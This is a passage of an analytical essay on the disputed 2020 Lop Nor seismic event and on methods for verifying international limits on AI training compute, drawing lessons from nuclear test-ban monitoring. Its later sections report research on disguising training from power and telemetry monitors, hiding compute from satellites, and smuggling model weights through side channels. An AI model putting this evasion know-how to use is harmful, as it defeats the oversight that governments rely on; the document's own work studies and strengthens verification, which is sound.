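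Locating an event from one station is much harder than detecting it. The CTBTO's published coordinates put the two events about 60 km apart and, as Osugi notes, well over 100 km from the test site. They also put the events about 870 km from Makanchi, not 720. All the proposed locations lie in nearly the same direction from the station, so the disagreement is mainly about distance. A 150 km error would require misjudging the gap between the P and S waves by about 15 seconds. That is a large error, but a weak S wave can be hard to pick out, especially when a second event follows 12 seconds after the first.

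The CTBTO did not give a margin of error for its coordinates. NORSAR, which found the signal independently, cautioned that nobody could locate its source precisely. The public data therefore cannot show whether the event happened at the test site, as Yeaw said it did.

### From magnitude 2.75 to hundreds of tons

For a coupled explosion in hard rock, the Semipalatinsk formula converts magnitude 2.75 to

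log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, so Y is about 5 tons.

The fixed-depth formula gives log Y = 2.75 − 4.4 = −1.65, or about 22 tons. Ford reports that Yeaw estimated 10 tons for a nuclear device or 5 tons for a chemical charge. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. The table multiplies these yields by decoupling factors of 20, from the low end of the chemical shots in hard rock, and 70, from the Sterling test in salt.

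| Basis for the coupled yield | Coupled | Decoupling factor 20 | Decoupling factor 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk formula | 5 tons | 110 tons | 380 tons |
| Yeaw | 10 tons | 200 tons | 700 tons |
| Fixed-depth formula | 22 tons | 450 tons | 1,600 tons |
| NORSAR | 3–15 tons | 60–300 tons | 210–1,050 tons |

Most of these results are in the hundreds of tons, so the signal is consistent in size with the kind of test DiNanno described. But he used "hundreds of tons" for tests that China was preparing, and no American official has given a decoupled yield for the 2020 event.

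The factor of 20 is more relevant because, as Liang points out, China conducted its earlier tests at Lop Nor in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a dry lake bed is not a thick salt formation. The National Research Council's seismologists thought a cautious tester in hard rock would count on a factor of only 10 to 20. With Yeaw's figure of 10 tons, that implies a device of 100 to 200 tons.

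A 300-ton test would take substantial engineering. If 1 kt needs a cavity 25 metres in radius, 300 tons needs one about 17 metres in radius, with a volume of roughly 20,000 cubic metres. That is seven times the volume of the largest chamber planned for the Nevada experiments, and miners would have to remove about 50,000 tons of granite to make it. But the State Department had reported extensive excavation at Lop Nor before the event, so work on this scale cannot be ruled out.

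*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. It argues that so large a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion was decoupled, and the only reason to think it was decoupled is the accusation itself. Without decoupling, the explosion was about as large as 5 tons of conventional explosive, a third the size of a permitted chemical charge that the United States fired in Nevada in October 2023.

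### Explosion, earthquake or mine blast

The best seismic evidence for an explosion comes from comparing P and S waves. NORSAR found that the P waves were strong relative to the S waves, as they usually are in an explosion. It added that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. An earthquake sends out S waves unevenly, so a station that lies in a direction where they are weak records a signal like an explosion's. Analysts normally avoid this problem by comparing stations in several directions, which is impossible here.

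Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" and that his institute could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test. Seismologists still disagree about the North Korean event of May 2010, which several stations recorded.

SWP attributes the second event, 12 seconds after the first, to the collapse of the explosion cavity, and says that neither earthquakes nor ordinary mine blasts produce such a pair. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) agrees that a collapse could explain the pair, but says two ordinary earthquakes could too. A collapse is also hard to reconcile with a high decoupling factor, because a fully decoupled explosion leaves the cavity wall undamaged and is therefore unlikely to bring it down. If the explosion did damage the wall enough to bring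 it down, the decoupling factor was probably closer to the 12 to 15 measured at Azgir. The CTBTO's coordinates, if they are roughly right, count against a collapse at any decoupling factor, because it would have to happen at the cavity, not 60 km away.

Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the signal. In his view, nothing published so far was "uniquely explosive", uniquely nuclear or uniquely from the test site. Osugi adds that no government has announced detecting radioactive gas or particles from the event. There might be none after a well-contained test, as North Korea's 2009 explosion showed, so their absence is weak evidence either way.

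Ivan Kitov's study looked for weak events that the data centre had missed. He is a seismologist who helped write the standard description of the centre's methods. He used waveform cross-correlation, the template-matching technique that Schaff and colleagues applied to North Korea. The steps were as follows:

- Kitov chose 76 well-recorded events from the centre's bulletins as templates, spread over a region about 750 km across that includes Lop Nor.
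- He searched three days of records from the treaty's stations, 21 to 23 June, because early news reports gave only a date. He set each station's sensitivity to allow about one detection a minute.
- Software then grouped the detections into events when their arrival times at different stations agreed to within two seconds.

The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which led Kitov to attribute most of them to open-pit mining and other industry. The disputed signal, at 09:18, also falls in those hours. He did not identify any of the 30 as a possible nuclear test, and no analyst had reviewed the automatic results.

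The study is weak evidence against a test at Lop Nor. At regional distances a template can detect only events within several kilometres of its own source, and 76 templates cannot cover an area that large. The templates also came from bulletins issued since 2003, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, so none of them recorded a nuclear explosion. A better search would use records of the old tests. Waldhauser and colleagues precisely located China's underground explosions at Lop Nor, of which there were at least 22, and judged 18 of the locations good enough to calibrate the treaty's stations. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, cited by Liang, suggests that templates from known test sites could allow the network to detect explosions of a few tons or less.

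Kitov's count gives a rough estimate of the odds of a coincidence. If the thirty events in three days were spread evenly over the region, there would be about one a day within 150 km of the test site and a 5% chance of one in any given hour. The events actually cluster around mines, so these figures are only a guide. If American officials knew the hour of a Chinese test from other sources and then found a signal at that hour, a chance match would be unlikely. If they knew only the day, or started from the signal, an unrelated event would not be surprising. A coincidence of that kind misled American analysts in 1997, when they mistook the Kara Sea earthquake for a Russian test.

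Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in those tunnels without leaving visible signs. They also searched public earthquake databases and found nothing at the site, only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away, whose time matches that of the 10:38 event in Kitov's study. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis had also found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data, according to Michigan Public (2026). Public catalogues seldom list events as small as magnitude 2.75 in remote regions, so neither search could have ruled out an explosion of that size.

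Later images are more suggestive, but they show China's general activity, not the 2020 event. Science describes new tunnels and drilling rigs, and the imagery analyst Renny Babiarz thinks that two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for nuclear tests. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites. United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a 9 March Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies believe China has run a series of very small tests in recent years. If the agencies have good evidence for a series, the 2020 accusation depends much less on the seismic signal, but outsiders have not seen that evidence and cannot judge it.

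China would have reasons to test. It has conducted only 45 acknowledged nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal. Liang, drawing on the National Research Council, explains that tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield devices, while tests between 100 tons and 1 kt can help improve or validate implosion designs. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957, an American safety test expected to have almost no nuclear yield produced 500 tons.

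### Where the figure of 500 tons comes from

The National Academy of Sciences' panel concluded in 2002 that the complete network could detect explosions of 30 to 60 tons across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. Floyd's figure of 500 tons is roughly ten times as large, although the network has grown greatly since 2002. Floyd did not explain in his February statements how the CTBTO arrived at this figure. The table shows how much each change of assumption narrows the gap between the two estimates.

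| What the figure describes | Magnitude (mb) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in most of Asia, all 50 primary stations, hard rock | 3.0–3.25 | 30–60 tons |
| Detection in most of Asia, the 38 primary stations running in 2007 | 3.4 | About 90 tons |
| Identification in most of Asia, at half a unit above detection | 3.9 | 185–315 tons |
| Detection anywhere in the world, in regions that absorb P waves like Nevada | 3.8 | 460–560 tons |

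The largest increases come from requiring identification instead of detection, and from covering the whole world instead of the best-monitored continents. A promise to every member state has to hold for the southern oceans and unfavourable geology, so 500 tons is a reasonable round number for the whole network. It is also close to the yield of North Korea's first test, the smallest nuclear explosion the network has certainly detected.

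Kitov plotted the magnitudes of more than 5,000 events that the data centre had listed in the region around Lop Nor between 2003 and 2025. The list appears complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, which is 0.6 units above the published threshold for Asia and corresponds to an explosion of 250 to 400 tons in hard rock. Some of the gap probably comes from the early years, when fewer stations were running. But Kitov also reports that in earlier experiments, cross-correlation added 50% to 70% more events that analysts accepted under the centre's own rules. The stations had recorded these events, but routine processing had missed them.

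This performance falls short of the published estimates. A threshold map shows whether three stations should pick up a signal, and it is drawn on the assumption that software and analysts will then assemble the signals into an event. They have apparently often failed to do so for events near Lop Nor between magnitude 3.4 and 4.0. The North Korean tests could not reveal this problem, because all of them were at least magnitude 4.1 and analysts gave them special attention.

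Floyd has added to the confusion by describing the 500-ton level inconsistently. On 6 February he called it the yield that the network can detect, but the second statement gave it as the level at which the network can identify explosions. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, used "detect" again on 23 February, then told the same audience that the network registers "extremely small events" whose origin it cannot always determine. "Identify" is more accurate, because the network detected the two events at issue, which were far smaller than 500 tons. In April, according to Rudaw, Floyd said that his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tons.

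People who treat 500 tons as the smallest test anyone would notice therefore underestimate the network, as critics in the Senate did in 1999 when they treated the one-kiloton goal the same way. But the 500-ton figure applies to coupled explosions, and the network probably could not identify a well-decoupled test of that size from seismic waves alone.

### What an inspection could add

The treaty's drafters expected some cases that seismology could not settle. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the verification system combines the monitoring network with consultation between governments, confidence-building measures and on-site inspection. Osugi writes that the United States could have asked China for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO, and then requested an inspection if the answer was unsatisfactory. He also suggests that advance notice of large chemical blasts might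 have prevented the suspicion. But that measure covers only blasts of 300 tons or more, and a chemical explosion that produced this signal would have been about 5 tons.

Inspectors would look for a cavity. *Science* describes sensors that measure small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, and seismometer arrays that map what lies below by recording artificial vibrations. The CTBTO planned to try out such equipment in Namibia in 2026. Finding a large empty chamber in granite would support the American account, but would not prove that a nuclear device had gone off inside it. Because the xenon-133 has decayed completely after six years, inspectors would have to find longer-lived radioactive debris underground and show that it did not come from one of China's earlier tests.

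An inspection request would also have to cover the right place. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, and a circle of that size around either of the CTBTO's locations for the event would include neither the other location nor the test site. To inspect the tunnels at Lop Nor, the United States would have to base its request largely on its own intelligence and share enough of it to persuade other governments.

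Until the treaty enters into force and allows inspections, the most useful evidence is probably in China. Paul Richards told Science that the China Earthquake Administration's large seismometer network must have recorded the event, and urged outsiders to encourage China to share the data. A few stations as close to Lop Nor as those that revealed the May 2010 event in North Korea could locate the 2020 event to within a few kilometres and record P and S waves from several directions. If it was an earthquake or a mine blast, China could probably show this without revealing anything about its weapons. SWP treats China's failure to explain the event convincingly as a reason to take the accusation seriously. That is fair, but China has also withheld most of this network's data when it faced no accusation.

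The United States could also release more, starting with how it learned the date of the alleged test. It may have good reasons to protect its sources, but if it withholds that information, other governments must decide how far to trust it.

Other proposals concern future experiments. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball argued for voluntary measures of this kind in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. He also said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing. The Biden administration had already invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but according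 to SWP, China and Russia declined.

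## What has been estimated and tested for AI verification

No treaty yet limits how much computing power a state may use to develop AI, so there have been no violations to detect. Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with such a treaty, and in 2025 and 2026 they tested some, mostly in laboratories and simulations. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

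Most of the proposals focus on hardware. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months for the largest models. Proposed limits usually apply to training rather than inference, which is the use of the finished model, and they count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which cap training at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California.

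A state could break such an agreement in three ways:

- It could build a large cluster of chips without declaring it.
- It could declare the chips but secretly train a model on them, for instance while claiming to run only inference.
- It could declare a training run and then exceed the limits.

The early literature consists mostly of designs and expert judgement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, that developers keep records linking each snapshot to a permitted run, and that governments track chips through the supply chain. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) described ten methods and left red-teaming, in which a team plays the violator, to future work. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed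 18 experts and proposed six layers of checks that use the chips, separate devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Most of the measured detection rates date from 2026.

### Finding data centres from outside

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its analysts usually learn of a site from an announcement, a news story or an earlier database, then look for it in satellite images. They count the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimate electrical power from the count, and then estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. This figure is weak evidence about hidden sites, because the search starts from public information.

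Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The largest error it describes came from misidentifying the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which led to an impossibly high estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for the building.

Smaller sites are harder to find. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what can be detected at each cluster size, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The last column shows how long the cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, using Epoch AI's figure of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100.

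| Cluster | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 14 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 6 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 58 days |

Chips run well below peak speed in real training, so a run would take longer than this. But a container that no satellite analyst would notice could still exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. The same container would need at least 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 10,000-chip cluster would need about two months. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴. A violator could still evade the higher ceiling by spreading its run over many small sites. Koopmanschap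 and Barten expect that the ceiling will have to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability.

The best test of detection by size used software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. Four is a small number, and the results assume that nobody is hiding the site. They also leave out false alarms. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested several general-purpose satellite-image models on recognising types of infrastructure. The best model scored 0.51 on data centres, compared with 0.29 for a baseline that used random features. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms.

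Large data centres can also lack the usual visible signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Electricity records are a second way to find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, while a 0.1 MW cluster would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The verifier would also need utilities in the suspected country to cooperate.

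*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding a cluster from satellites by putting it underwater. It finds that the heat from a submerged data centre would be practically undetectable, that listening for one is plausible, and that the best chance of photographing one is during installation. On concealment in general, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They base this on their own reasoning, since no researcher has tested it by trying to hide a data centre from analysts.

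### Counting and locating chips

Verifiers could instead track chips from the factory, since almost every advanced AI chip passes through a few points in the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and does most of the packaging, three companies make the fast memory, and one, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Inspectors at those plants could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

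Outsiders have to trace chips that have already been sold through company reports and sales data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and as of July 2026 Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites.

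Servers could check the location of AI chips by timing their replies. Each modern AI chip carries a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity, a process called attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a random message and times how long the chip takes to return it signed with its key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers together can narrow the area, much as seismic stations locate an event from arrival times. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the key and having another machine answer.

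*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a system for checking chip location by network timing would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The estimate is based on a proposed design rather than a trial. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider network timing useful but insufficient on its own in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips.

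### Telling training from other work

A state might declare its chips truthfully but lie about how it uses them. Training is hard to disguise because it involves more work than inference on the same text. The chips run the text through the model, then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with it.

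In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other programs on nine types of chip, and trained a classifier to sort them. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training.

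Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how many got through, and retrained the classifier on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. In three of the five rounds, at least one new disguise cut detection to 20% or less. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. When they held one family at a time out of training, to simulate an unanticipated disguise, it detected 95% on average. It detected only 43% to 87% when the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier. On machines with up to eight chips working together, it detected over 99% of disguised training. The multi-chip result matters more for an agreement because large models need many chips.

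All these results assume that the operator cannot falsify the counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant hardware and software needed to guarantee this do not yet exist.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training from inference and from other computing, with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not been trained on.

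The researchers tested four disguises, each with a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. The researchers then added a rule aimed at the fourth, which raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The 48% to 88% range is a better guide to how a verifier would do against a new disguise, because the researchers added the rule only after they knew what to look for. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

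A verifier that looked for any departure from the declared work would not need to anticipate disguises. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded one chip's current during each kind of permitted work, then had software raise an alarm whenever later readings looked different. The software detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. When training was disguised in five ways, the software still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained it. The model had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted the disguise to the detector.

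The weak point of this method is the recording of permitted work. If the verifier leaves some of that work out, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least alert the verifier to a problem. If the operator runs training while the verifier is recording, the monitor can miss later training and appear to work normally. The verifier can test the monitor on known training, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every such failure.

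False alarms would also become a problem at scale. One in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 1,100 an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a single alarm. A verifier could combine readings from many chips, but no experiment has yet shown how well that would work.

Agreements may not give inspectors access to individual chips, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power draw of a whole data centre and tests whether one meter on its supply could detect the once-a-second training cycle. The cycle speeds up and slows down during a run, so the paper uses a sonar method that follows a drifting tone. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings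 a second.

They then simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. The most effective disguise, which makes the amount of work in each cycle irregular, hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. But a violator has to stay hidden for the whole run, and a test that accumulates evidence caught 87% of these runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Watching for longer would catch few of the rest, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

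In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result, nearly doubling the chips or time needed. A less effective version required 267% more. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger false detections, and that all the power data came from a model, not a real data centre.

### Checking a declared run

To check a declared training run, a verifier can repeat parts of it. The operator saves snapshots of the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings used between them, and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each record so that it cannot alter them later. The verifier picks some segments at random, re-runs them on trusted hardware and compares the results. If it re-runs a share f of the segments and the operator has falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least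 one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Re-running 1% of the segments gives a 63% chance of catching an operator who falsified 100 of them and a 95% chance of catching one who falsified 300. An operator who needs to falsify only a few is therefore likely to escape detection unless the verifier re-runs a much larger share.

The comparison also has to be exact, or nearly so. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and an operator could hide changes within the margin allowed for those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce inference output bit for bit if it knows the hardware, software versions, weights and batch sizes. This would remove the margin for inference, but the operator has to disclose those details.

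Other projects try to reduce the computing that checks require. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that re-runs only selected blocks of a model inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor isolated from the operator. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a dishonest trainer and replaces most of the repeated work with hash checks that take little computing. *OVIG* (2026) checks the gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, and its security tests include two kinds of attack. It aims to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), replaying saved snapshots takes little computing but gives only statistical guarantees. Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees but require a lot of computing.

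None of these checks can reveal work that the operator never declared. A verifier could look for undeclared work by monitoring the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a cluster, which would let the verifier detect whether the operator later presented a different version of that traffic. An operator could still hide messages in permitted traffic, but very slow leaks are of little use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that smuggling out a model with 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years.

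A power meter could also limit how much undeclared work fits alongside the declared work, because every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a declared operation can cost anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden one costs 1. An operator who declares 100 operations and runs them as cheaply as possible uses 100 units, while an honest operator might have used 150. It can spend the other 50 on 50 hidden operations without raising suspicion. In general,

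hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + S] / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy cost of a declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and S is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, such as cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, that is 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is an upper bound that a real operator might not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also designed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier imposes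 the most restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions.

A power meter is therefore far better at detecting training than at measuring how much takes place, just as a seismogram can reveal an explosion without establishing its yield. A verifier with only the meter could miss that a run was twice its declared size. With the extra restrictions, the uncertainty is small enough to help enforce a ceiling.

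### On-site inspection

Inspectors can do some of this work without new technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that they could visit data centres under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties, count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. These visits need a more detailed agreement than satellite monitoring does, because the state has to let inspectors in. Inspectors also need to know where a data centre is, so they cannot find an undeclared cluster on their own.

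Koopmanschap and Barten expect continuous inspector access, combined with cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running of declared work, to be enough to prevent violations at known sites. If doubt remained, inspectors could have a whole building's electricity cut off and check that it stayed off. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, although disagreement over inspections helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise assume strong political support for an agreement. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, chose pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make their conclusions more robust.

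Some violations would not need many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research itself, some aimed at finding secret projects, and ranks them by an informal assessment of cost and benefit.

The table gives the best available figure for each method.

| Method | Best available estimate | Kind of evidence | Tested against an adversary? |
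|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Every site above 10 MW found, all four smaller ones missed | Software test on a small sample | No |
| Electricity records | 10 MW sites stand out only from ordinary buildings | Calculation | No |
| Chip accounting | 15.7 of 20.2 million chips traced to an owner | Reconstruction from available records | No |
| Chip location by signal delay | Under $1 million over several years | Expert estimate | None reported |
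| Counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy, 43–87% detection of the hardest unseen disguises | Laboratory, nine chip types | Yes, five rounds |
| Current probe with a trained classifier | 97% accuracy, 48–88% detection of the hardest unseen disguise | Laboratory, one chip | Yes, four disguises |
| Current probe compared with recorded permitted work | 188 of 188 hidden episodes, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Laboratory, one chip | Partly, with no adaptive operator |
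| Power meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% in five minutes, 87% of the hardest runs within a day | Simulation | Yes, eight strategies, all simulated |
| Power meter as a limit on hidden work | Between 0.059 and 1.16 times declared capacity | Theory and laboratory measurements | Yes, by worst-case calculation and one designed schedule |
| Network monitoring | Over three years to leak a large model at 5 kilobits a second | Calculation | None reported |
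| Re-running declared work | Exact match for inference if the verifier knows the full set-up | Laboratory | Partly, for some training checks |
| On-site inspection | No detection rate | Expert judgement | None reported |

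## Which lessons from seismic monitoring apply to AI verification

Researchers have tested few AI verification methods by trying to defeat them, and so far they have tested only methods they built themselves. Several writers have looked to nuclear arms control to judge how much trust such methods deserve. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most thorough comparison.

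### Baker's case for optimism

Baker reviewed agreements that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, agreements that limit the American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest monitoring system in each group has had no known major failure. Baker concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, if researchers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a modest early system that they can expand quickly.

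This record contains little evidence about test bans, mainly North Korea's six tests. Baker calls these "some evidence" of effectiveness, but the last five were too large to miss. Baker also wrote in 2023 that there was no clear, prominent case of a state violating a test ban. Since February 2026 the United States has said that China violated one, and outsiders cannot determine whether it did.

The failures Baker describes are more useful to people designing AI agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, at first inspected only the facilities that states declared. Iraq nearly built a bomb under this system, partly in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the inspectors missed.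 The agency gained wider powers in the late 1990s and has had no known failures under them, but this is weak evidence that they work, because Baker counts only one state, Iran, that has pursued a weapons programme while those powers applied to it.

Baker also considers the political obstacles to AI inspections. Governments may resist them because of secrecy, cost or a lack of legal precedent, and for each obstacle Baker finds a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar one at least as hard. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and inspectors under the New START treaty counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design.

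Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in AI these obstacles make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis software does not break the cycle, because software that can find a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data.

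This is a good objection to Baker's approach of taking the obstacles one at a time. But the covered warheads show that inspectors can sometimes get the number they need without learning the secret. As Daley acknowledges, nobody has yet shown that they can do the same for a cluster of AI chips against a determined state.

### Why the estimates for coupled explosions held up

The detection thresholds published before North Korea's first nuclear test were close to what the seismic network achieved that day. Seismologists had several advantages in making these estimates, and AI verifiers have only some of them.

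One advantage of seismic monitoring was that a tester who fires a device in close contact with rock cannot stop the rock from carrying the waves. Chips also unavoidably use energy and give off heat, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The once-a-second power rhythm that distinguishes training comes from how developers currently divide work among chips, and they can change it, though doing so has drawbacks. Better software would not help much with ordinary runs, because the tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built already comes within 0.04 of the best detection rate theoretically possible on their simulated data.

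Earthquakes also helped seismologists calibrate the network. It detects thousands of earthquakes a year, while the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring* reports fewer than a dozen nuclear tests detected since 1996. Without waiting for a test, seismologists could therefore measure how waves travel and how often each station misses an event.

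The AI counterpart is ordinary commercial computing. Data centres train and run models every day, and each could supply records of what permitted work looks like. But the records belong to the companies, and Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate all their data-centre power readings. A few companies could fill this gap by voluntarily sharing their records.

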